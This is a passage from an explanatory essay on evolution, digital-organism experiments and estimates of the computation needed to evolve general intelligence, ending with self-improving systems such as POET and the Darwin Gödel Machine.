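The soup beats uniform random sampling by a factor of about six, but random sampling with a better mix of bytes beats the soup by a factor of about ten. This comparison somewhat favours random sampling, because a new random tape replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only 1 or 2 per cent of them. When Knierim and colleagues restricted random mutation to those rates and kept the better mix, it needed between 2 and 4 million programs, which is still slightly better than the soup. The better mix also relies on a person knowing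 which bytes are instructions. Still, the result is a serious problem for the idea that interaction is an unusually good way of discovering replicators, and Knierim and colleagues no longer hold that idea.

Their analysis does not undermine the takeover itself. Random sampling can find a replicator, but the replicator can spread only if tapes interact. So in the soup, replicators emerge slowly and largely by accident, then multiply very fast. If anything, a larger role for luck makes it harder to forecast when one will appear.

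### When copying makes room for other abilities

A program that only copies itself is no nearer to intelligence than Tierra's parasites were. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) therefore gave programs a task as well. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, and divided them among 32 populations. Each population had its own polynomial to evaluate, such as a quadratic. A program that gave correct answers to three test inputs had a chance of between 70 and almost 100 per cent of getting an interaction, and the chance was higher if it used fewer steps. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance. An interaction gave a program the opportunity to copy itself, but its own code had to do the copying.

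Over a million epochs, the programs evolved the ability to copy themselves and to solve polynomials, but not steadily. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time with a long chain of paired instructions that filled the whole tape. As they spread, the number of polynomials the populations could solve fell, because these replicators had no room for arithmetic and displaced programs that did. Later a second kind of replicator appeared that needed only a few bytes, because it was built around a single Z80 instruction that copies an entire block of memory. Once it took over, the number of solved polynomials recovered and then grew well beyond its earlier level.

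Someone tracking only the number of solved tasks would have seen a decline just before the most important improvement. The new copying method freed the space needed to solve polynomials, but it solved none itself, and the gains came afterwards.

The experiment also bears on whether partial credit would have smoothed Avida's jumps. Cicala and colleagues set the entire population one polynomial at a time, which gave each task 32 times as many programs as before. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and rewarding near misses made no significant difference. Programs solved far more tasks when the 32 smaller populations ran side by side and 5 per cent of interactions paired a program with a partner from the whole soup, because solutions to easy polynomials could then serve as starting points for hard ones. Evolution may therefore reach a difficult ability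 by building on other abilities rather than on poorer versions of the same one, in which case someone tracking only the difficult ability would miss the earlier steps.

Evolving the copying method did not itself improve problem-solving. When the researchers supplied perfect copying, the programs solved more of the harder tasks, though by fewer different routes. The tasks were also simple and of one kind, and 32 bytes leave little room for more complex ones.

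### Transitions in the history of life

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. They suggested that those that did may have done so through a series of transitions that changed how organisms store and transmit information. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list of transitions to seven: protocells; the genetic code, and with it the first true cells; eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus; plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plants; multicellular organisms; insect colonies and similar animal societies; and human societies with language. In a typical transition, units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of something larger.

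The word "transition" describes how different the start and end are and doesn't imply that the change was quick. Szathmáry divides each transition into the formation of the larger unit, its maintenance and its later transformation, and his entry for the eukaryotic cell alone includes early sex, the capture of another cell, the nucleus and new forms of cell division. He calls transitions that have had little effect so far "limited", and thinks a few might still flourish in the next billions of years. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simple and complex organisms coexist after a transition, so the typical organism may hardly change while one lineage acquires new possibilities.

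Better evidence on speed comes from work on punctuated equilibrium, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's 1972 proposal that species stay much the same for millions of years and then change rapidly. Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees* (2025) describes a statistical model by Jordan Douglas and colleagues that estimates how much change happens when one lineage splits into two. From data on 27 living species and 52 fossils of squid, octopuses and their relatives, the model attributed 99 per cent of the evolution of body form to bursts near the splits. It found similar bursts in an ancient family of enzymes and in the Indo-European languages. However, the team has tried the model on little more than a dozen datasets, and a burst in the fossil record could contain many generations. The biologist Mark Pagel, who was not involved, regards the bursts as ordinary natural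 selection working extremely fast.

Body form isn't intelligence, of course. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, consider nervous systems directly and call the evolution of animals' mental abilities "a mostly incremental affair". Within it they identify five changes in the way information flows:

- Nerve nets without a centre, as in hydra, coordinate a body through local connections.
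- Central brains, as in flatworms, combine the senses and direct the whole body.
- Recurrent brains, as in insects, feed their outputs back to earlier stages.
- Laminated brains, in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, run several such loops in parallel and let them interact.
- Human brains can also modify their own flow of control.

The insect case shows why Barron and colleagues count these as transitions. When signals can circulate, they remain active after the stimulus has gone. This allows new kinds of working memory, which let an animal learn that two events separated in time belong together. Selection can't have favoured the loops for their usefulness to distant descendants. Barron and colleagues suggest that each new structure spread because it was more efficient or more robust at the time, much as the compact replicators in Cicala's soup tolerated mutations better than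 the ones they replaced.

They reconstruct this history from the brains of living animals, and other authors divide it differently, often by abilities such as imagination or language. Their account doesn't establish how long any of the five changes took. But it offers a plausible way for gradual selection to produce an uneven history, in which an unremarkable improvement in wiring occasionally makes a whole range of new abilities reachable.

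### Do mergers drive the big changes?

Barricelli came to believe that mutation and selection needed symbiosis to produce anything interesting. Ashford and colleagues think his symbioorganisms closely parallel the replicators in the 2024 soup, since in both cases local interactions produced self-copying structures that nobody had designed. A merger is an appealing explanation for jumps because it combines two sets of parts that already work, which a series of single mutations would take far longer to do.

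The eukaryotic cell is the best example. One cell engulfed another, and the descendants of the captured cell became mitochondria, which supply the larger cell with energy. Plastids have a similar origin. But *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* puts multicellular organisms and insect societies in a different class because they formed from related cells and related animals, so joining unlike partners was only one way to make a larger unit. Joining unlike partners also creates a problem, since each may gain by reproducing at the other's expense. Szathmáry therefore holds that a transition succeeds only if the larger unit somehow restrains evolution among its parts.

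Knierim and colleagues tested the idea in BFF. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that no program had copied together before, and they cancelled interactions in which a merger built on too many layers of earlier mergers or combined material from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the tighter limits. When copying was forbidden, replicators arose in 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs through changes to one byte at a time. The limits did prevent takeovers, but not necessarily because mergers matter for spread. Under this definition, a new replicator's first copy of itself can also count as a merger, so the limits may simply have stopped replicators from copying themselves.

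In Cicala's soup, most of the dominant replicators that the researchers inspected copied themselves without mixing code with a partner, although the researchers did not study mixing systematically. The movement of programs between populations mattered a great deal, but that is migration and needn't involve a merger. Mergers probably explain some of the largest changes in the history of life, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the general source of novelty.

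### What a quiet period can tell an observer

The usual pattern is a long period with little visible change, followed by a rare innovation that spreads rapidly. In the 2024 soup, if every epoch has the same small chance of starting a takeover, a 40 per cent chance over 16,000 epochs implies an average wait of about 31,000 epochs. The spread can then take only a few dozen.

If the chance of a takeover really is constant, the time already waited does not help predict how much longer the wait will be. A soup that has gone 16,000 epochs without a takeover still has a 40 per cent chance of one in the next 16,000, the same as at the start. The early epochs are consistent with a constant chance, which predicts about four takeovers in the first 128 epochs of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw three. That is too few to settle the matter, and the chance may well rise as the soup's composition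 changes. In Knierim and colleagues' table, the byte frequencies typical of a soup near takeover yield replicators about 17 times as often as uniform ones. Someone monitoring those frequencies might get some warning, but would first have to learn from earlier takeovers which frequencies were significant.

A population can also come closer to an innovation without any change in its fitness, so a graph of fitness would not show the approach. Neutral mutations accumulate, and one of them may put the population within a single step of something new. The biologist Richard Lenski, who led the Avida study, has kept 12 flasks of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, his laboratory noticed in 2003 that the bacteria in one flask had begun to feed on citrate, a chemical in their broth that the others could not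 use. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that two populations may look alike and be about equally fit, yet differ in hidden mutations that determine what they can evolve next.

Some quiet periods may instead occur because the environment isn't ready for the next change. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that complex cells, animals and humans appeared late because the Earth's surface only gradually became suitable for them, not because each step was wildly improbable. The paper presents this as a testable alternative to the improbable-steps view, not a refutation of it. If this is right, an observer who knew which condition was missing could have seen the change coming. The people running a digital world control its conditions, so they might end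 a long quiet period by adding a resource or changing a rule, perhaps without expecting to.

The most direct way to measure how close a population is to an innovation is to save the population at several points, restart each saved copy many times and count how often the innovation appears. Lenski's laboratory can do this with bacteria because it freezes samples every 500 generations, and it is even easier with digital organisms. If later copies produce the innovation more often than earlier ones, the population has moved closer. But researchers must already know which ability they are looking for, and when the average wait is 31,000 epochs, the restarts could take far more computing than the original run.

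## How much computation would it take to evolve general intelligence?

One explanation for the modest abilities of digital organisms is that their worlds have had too little computation. Experiments can't yet show how much would be enough, because none has produced anything like a mind. Several people have instead estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the natural selection that produced minds on Earth. Even the lower estimates come to about 10^41 operations, a hundred trillion times as many as OpenAI needed to train one of the leading models of 2026. These estimates also assume that intelligence didn't evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck. This is hard to check, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

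### What evolution's success implies

The philosopher David Chalmers states the evolutionary argument for AI in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec's comparison with birds and aircraft has the same form. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that the second premise can mean two things.

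The argument from evolution may be that a process without foresight found a design for intelligence, so such designs can't be terribly hard to find, and engineers, who do have foresight, should find one too, whether or not they imitate evolution. Or it may be that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much evolution as nature did, and that some of what evolves will be as intelligent as people.

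The version about difficulty assumes that engineers can solve any problem that blind selection solved without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom note that support for this assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution. They add that anyone with enough confidence in AI programmers doesn't need the argument, because they would expect programmers to solve even problems that blind evolution could not. The version about computers relies less on the ingenuity of engineers and more on the amount of computation required, which people can at least try to estimate.

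### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the number of FLOP in a computation measures its total work. FLOPS, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the speed, in FLOPS, that a computer would need to repeat the relevant part of evolution in one year.

Shulman and Bostrom first left out the evolution of cell chemistry. It may account for much of what evolution did, but engineers run their computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent it. On this view, the relevant history begins with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Testing each variant usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than organisms because testing an intelligent organism plausibly requires simulating its brain as it develops,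 learns and thinks.

Most of the neurons in the count belong to insects. There are about 10^19 insects alive, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This figure is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Before agriculture, humans made up less than a ten-millionth of that total, since there were fewer than 10 million people, each with under 10^11 neurons.

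The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. A model that represents whole groups of neurons might need 100 to 1,000 times less per neuron than the very simple model. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing speed by 10^9.

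| Type of neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOPS) | Speed needed to finish in one year (FLOPS) | Total work (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments, most expensive case | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, and all the models they quote need more than that.

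The slip is small compared with the width of the range, but correcting it strengthens one of their conclusions. The fastest supercomputer they knew of, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. A century brings about 15 tenfold increases, which is almost exactly enough to reach their printed lower figure. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 would take nearly 190.

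### Savings and hidden costs

Engineers might need far less computation than this, because natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence and is a wasteful way to produce it. A better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Selection may then work against intelligence, or favour it so weakly that each improvement spreads slowly and delays the later ones that depend on it. Much selection goes into other things, such as the race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.

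An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom suggest using intelligence tests that gradually get harder, and better balancing the refinement of working designs against the exploration of new ones, which would help a population escape local optima. A good test might also take far fewer operations than simulating a brain for an animal's whole life. But they found no basis for estimating how much computation all this would save. It could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

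On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which natural evolution didn't require. In the extreme case, a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to act in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years.

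They doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence, and expect an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better. This is plausible, but nobody has built such an environment. A simpler environment takes less computation per generation, but too much simplicity is one suspected reason why digital evolution stalls, so running more generations might not help.

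### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate to forecast transformative AI, a milestone close to general AI but defined by its effect on the world. According to the research institute Epoch AI, her method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. She made several guesses, called biological anchors, about how much computation it would take to train such a system, and calculated when somebody could afford each amount. Most of the guesses were based on the human brain. The largest, the evolution anchor, was the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

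Cotra estimated that animals together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, on average, for about a billion years, or 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP (quoted in Sempere, 2022, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). This is close to the lowest case in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, in which 10^25 neurons each perform one operation per second. The remaining difference arises because a billion years is nearer 3 × 10^16 seconds. But if a neuron's work is equivalent to 1,000 operations per second, Cotra's total is about a thousand times too small.

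Sempere objects that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to simulate evolution, because the animals also need an environment to live in. He doesn't dispute Cotra's figures for brains. Other critics rejected the whole approach. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, didn't trust the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculations irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since with enough growth people could eventually afford even a simulation of evolution.

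Cotra's model gave a 50 per cent chance that somebody could afford enough computation by about 2052. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that with the evolution anchor alone, the probability reached 50 per cent only around 2090 and then stayed near that level, partly because Cotra had limited how far costs could fall and methods could improve.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own forecast forward to about 2040, but the evolution anchor had little to do with the original error. Alexander traces it mainly to her assumption about better methods, which she had researched least. She expected them to make each unit of computation about 30 per cent more effective every year, and the actual improvement was about 200 per cent. Including hardware and spending, the forecast had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, against an actual 10.7-fold. After five years the two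 rates differ by a factor of about 230. Alexander adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, would hardly have changed the model's date. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own calculation comes to 10^41.)

### How far away are these totals in 2026?

The largest training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports a more recent New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's total is 10^14 times the GPT-6 Astra figure, and the totals in the table are between 3 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^24 times that figure.

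The most powerful data centre that Epoch AI lists is Colossus 2 in Memphis, equivalent to about 1,475,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI rates each H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, so the whole site can perform at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOPS. Even if its owner could use all of that for one computation, which may not be possible, Colossus 2 would need about a trillion years to complete Cotra's total and more than three trillion for the case in the table that needs the least computation.

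How long this would take depends heavily on Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings in computation. In the least demanding case, saving 5 orders of magnitude would still leave more than 30 million years of work for Colossus 2, and saving 10 would leave about 340 years. Saving 25 would let Colossus 2 finish even the most demanding case in less than two days.

In the least demanding case, the same saving would reduce the total to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a graphics processor performing 10^13 operations per second could complete in under an hour. Bejjani and colleagues ran their largest simulated beach on one graphics processor for ten hours and got agents that forage. This shows that artificial evolution doesn't bring such a saving automatically, though one may still be possible. Somebody would have to discover the environment and tests that make it possible, and that discovery might itself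 be the breakthrough.

### Was evolution on Earth just lucky?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human-level intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The fact that evolution produced it is much weaker evidence for this assumption than it seems.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligence. In both cases, all intelligent beings who look at their own past will find that evolution produced intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias caused by the fact that only worlds containing observers can be observed.

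These two cases combine luck with smoothness, which need not go together. In Avida, the function EQU always appeared abruptly, yet nearly half of the populations rewarded for all nine functions evolved it. Only luck affects the estimates of computation. If one Earth-like history in a million leads to human-level intelligence, a programmer should expect to simulate about a million histories, which adds six orders of magnitude to the estimate. Luck adds nothing if it was needed only for something the programmer can provide, such as a working cell or a stable climate.

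Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two leading approaches. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in your reference class, meaning those you count as relevantly like yourself. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, and the probability of heads rises from one half to 100/101.

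Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds become even.

Under self-sampling, our existence alone is not evidence about whether the evolution of intelligence took luck. Every evolved civilisation finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so the observation doesn't favour either. Under self-indication, it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because 10^1000 times as many planets would have observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion (10^24), it would make practically no difference to that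 conclusion.

Self-indication rules out, almost regardless of the evidence, that intelligence evolved on Earth only through extreme luck. It doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens, and few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere. A notorious consequence of self-indication is that anyone who gives the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Whatever the principle's merits in philosophy, an engineer would be unwise to base a computing budget on it.

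### Octopuses, crows and locks

With self-sampling, the history of life can still provide evidence, but only from events that human existence didn't require. Moravec's example of octopuses qualifies, since people could have existed without them. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved their good memories, visual communication and tool use independently. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If complex learning and tool use needed extraordinary luck, they would be unlikely to have evolved in several separate lines on one planet.

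This evidence covers only part of the evolution of human-level intelligence, though. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, which may also have had some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible. Either could have arisen by luck. Octopus brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, much as a chess program can't easily be turned into a general reasoner. No other animal has reached the human level, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans have wiped out or displaced their nearest competitors.

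The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on a typical planet like Earth, than the few billion years for which the planet stays habitable. He saw no reason to expect the two times to be close, and if intelligence typically evolved far faster, it should have appeared on Earth long ago. On this view, Earth was lucky that intelligence evolved while the planet was still habitable.

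But timing also limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to a series of locks that someone has one hour to pick by trial and error. Among the rare people who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end averages about the same. If *n* steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance of happening at any moment, the chance of finishing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t^n*. Intelligence took about 4.4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion years for which the Earth will be habitable, or 80 per cent. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish at least this early is therefore 0.8^*n*. This is 51 per cent for three steps, 21 per cent for seven and only about 1 per cent for twenty, so hundreds of lucky steps are practically ruled out.

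The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Together with the evidence from octopuses and crows, this suggests that the most improbable steps, if there were any, came early, perhaps before brains existed. That would help engineers, who can skip most of the early steps. However, the calculation depends on the model. Mills and colleagues propose instead that each advance became possible only when conditions on the Earth's surface were suitable, which would weaken both Carter's inference and the limit on the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at best.

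### Do engineers need to repeat evolution?

These calculations would matter less if researchers could do evolution's work themselves. Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that they probably will. He objects to a common picture in which an automated search, such as training a neural network, plays the part of evolution and discovers a general intelligence whose workings its makers don't understand.

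Byrnes thinks a different comparison fits better. The human genome corresponds to the code that researchers write, a person's learning over a lifetime corresponds to training, and the adult mind corresponds to the trained system. Researchers take the place of evolution in this comparison. They do use automated search to adjust details of their learning algorithms, but they choose the basic design themselves.

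Byrnes's main reason is that automated search works well when its target is complicated but takes little computation to run, because the search can then try millions of versions. A program that recognises trucks in photographs fits this description, since nobody could write down all the details of shape and colour it relies on. Learning algorithms, by contrast, have fairly simple principles, and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Byrnes points out that people invented all the well-known ones directly, as they did aircraft, rather than evolving them.

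There are minor exceptions. Byrnes admits that GPT-3, an early large language model, arguably contains a learning procedure discovered in training, though he doubts it is the kind needed for general AI. Clune's proposal to have an algorithm generate general AI deliberately attempts what Byrnes considers unlikely. Still, Byrnes's argument is a persuasive account of how most AI research has worked, so an estimate of evolution's computation is a poor guide to how much engineers will need.

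If Byrnes is right, training should be compared with one human lifetime. Using Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a brain of 10^11 very simple neurons performs about 10^14 operations per second, the same as Moravec's final estimate, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over 20 years. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's training used as much computation as about 16,000 human upbringings. With the most detailed neuron model, the lifetime total would be about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, so nobody can say with confidence that computing power is already sufficient. But if the lower figure is about right, any remaining obstacle is probably the lack of a better learning algorithm, which would be McCarthy's missing idea. Byrnes says general AI doesn't exist yet because nobody has invented the learning algorithm it needs, just as nobody had invented the one GPT-3 needed in 2015.

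His objection doesn't refute the version of the evolutionary argument that concerns difficulty. Engineers who design a learning algorithm still benefit from the fact that a workable one exists, and the octopuses still suggest that some kinds are not too hard to find. But finding one this way mostly takes human research, which evolution's total FLOP can't measure.

### What can the estimates say about dates?

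In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's framework as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, not to predict it exactly. The evolution anchor could serve as the outer limit. If all else failed, people could eventually afford enough computation to repeat evolution, and any more efficient method would produce transformative AI sooner.

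But the outer limit is very uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run could reach Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. With the hardware trend Shulman and Bostrom used, a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, it would take about 94 years. The faster trend depends on companies spending much more each year, which they can't do indefinitely, so 20 years is very optimistic.

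The unknown savings in computation matter even more. Saving 5 orders of magnitude instead of 25 delays the date by about 29 years at the faster rate and 134 years at the slower one. A realistic environment or an improbable step in evolution could delay it by as much again, and if Hard Intelligence is correct, there is no useful limit. The date is therefore an upper bound only for someone who already accepts that evolution wasn't very lucky and that an environment requiring fairly little computation would be enough.

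Current AI gives some reason to think that engineers will need much less computation than evolution did. Alexander reported in February 2026 that AI systems were already completing tasks that take people hours, and their developers had used only a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP. However, these systems learn from human writing, so they start with the results of a search that evolution and human culture have already carried out. A population of digital organisms that began with random code would not have that advantage.

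Even with enough computation, the date of success would remain uncertain, because evolutionary runs can have such long quiet periods. Someone who knew a run's computing budget could work out when it would have to stop, but not when, or whether, it would produce a mind.

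## Do today's self-improving systems follow the evolutionary route?

Today's self-improving systems follow the evolutionary route only in part. Several systems built since 2025 keep a population of programs, vary them, test the variants and make more variants of the better ones. But the variations come from a language model that has learned from human writing, and people choose the tests. This makes the search far quicker than evolution among digital organisms. So far these systems have improved algorithms and the software around language models, but none has evolved the model that proposes its changes.

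### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In 2019 Clune contrasted two ways of making general AI. One is the "manual" approach, which he thought nearly all researchers were taking. People first discover the components of intelligence, such as kinds of memory, attention and exploration, and then combine them in one machine. He listed more than 50 possible components and said the list was far from complete. Combining them would be hard because a component that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined about 6 to 13.

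The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible automatically. Its three "pillars" are a search for architectures (the ways in which a neural network's parts connect), a search for the learning algorithm itself, and the generation of environments in which AI learns, preferably in an order that suits what it can already do. Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. The search doesn't have to be Darwinian, but evolution is his main inspiration, and he calls this the only approach that is certain to work, because it already has. Its past success doesn't show how much computation it would take to repeat, as the argument about lucky planets explains.

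Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would probably reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. In computer vision, researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed features for a learning algorithm to use. From about 2012 they let the algorithm learn the features too, which worked better. Clune expected the same shift in the design of AI itself. An AI-generating algorithm could also use more computing power as soon as it became available, and a small team could start on one right away, whereas combining dozens of components might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

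Clune also expected the manual approach to produce the more useful systems in the near to medium term, and he was right. People designed the architectures and learning algorithms of large language models, and the self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 are built around these models.

### POET, which evolves the problems too

Clune explains why letting the programs with the highest scores on an intelligence test reproduce would fail to evolve intelligence. In an example he takes from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to breed bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores wouldn't show which ones to breed. A test can also mislead, since rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

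Clune therefore preferred a search that keeps inventing new challenges. His early example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which he helped create. POET uses one list of numbers to describe an obstacle course of hills, gaps and tree stumps, and another to set the neural network that controls a simulated robot. It improves the robot on an easy course until the robot does well enough, then copies the course with small changes. It discards the new course if it is too hard for all the current robots or too easy for them. Otherwise, it copies the robot that does best on the new course and improves the copy there, while the original continues on the old course.

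POET could also move robots between existing courses. Often a robot from another course replaced one that had stopped improving, and eventually did much better. Cicala's soup benefited similarly when programs that could solve easy polynomials became starting points for solving harder ones. But POET can describe only obstacle courses with its numbers, so it could run forever without producing a robot that opens a door or plays chess.

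### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, such proofs can almost never be found. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Clune was a senior author.

Their system, the DGM, evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model never changes, but the agent can edit the program. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file at a time. One round of evolution goes as follows:

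1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children get a further 140.
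5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances success against novelty. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. The system therefore keeps returning to agents with few children, including weak ones.

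Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench (% solved) | Polyglot subset (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before evolution | 20 | 14 |
| Full DGM | 50 | 38 |
| Best agent always chosen as parent | 39.7 | 30 |
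| Original agent makes every change | 39 | 28 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23 | 14 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the leading human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, which solved 51 per cent of the same tasks.

The archive made the greatest difference. Without it, the system made almost no progress, because a bad change handicapped every later version. Self-modification mattered less. When the original agent made every change, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. A full run also cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for a run without the archive or without self-modification, so extra computation may explain some of its lead.

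The history of the best SWE-bench agent resembles those in Avida. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as some Avida populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation. Another change replaced the crude editing command with one that finds and replaces a particular piece of text. This is an ordinary convenience for a programmer, but it led to many of the later improvements, which came from descendants of the agent with the new command.

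It is less clear how far these improvements carry over to other language models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the agent evolved on Polyglot to two other models, it beat the original by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points. They count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second is very weak.

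### AlphaEvolve

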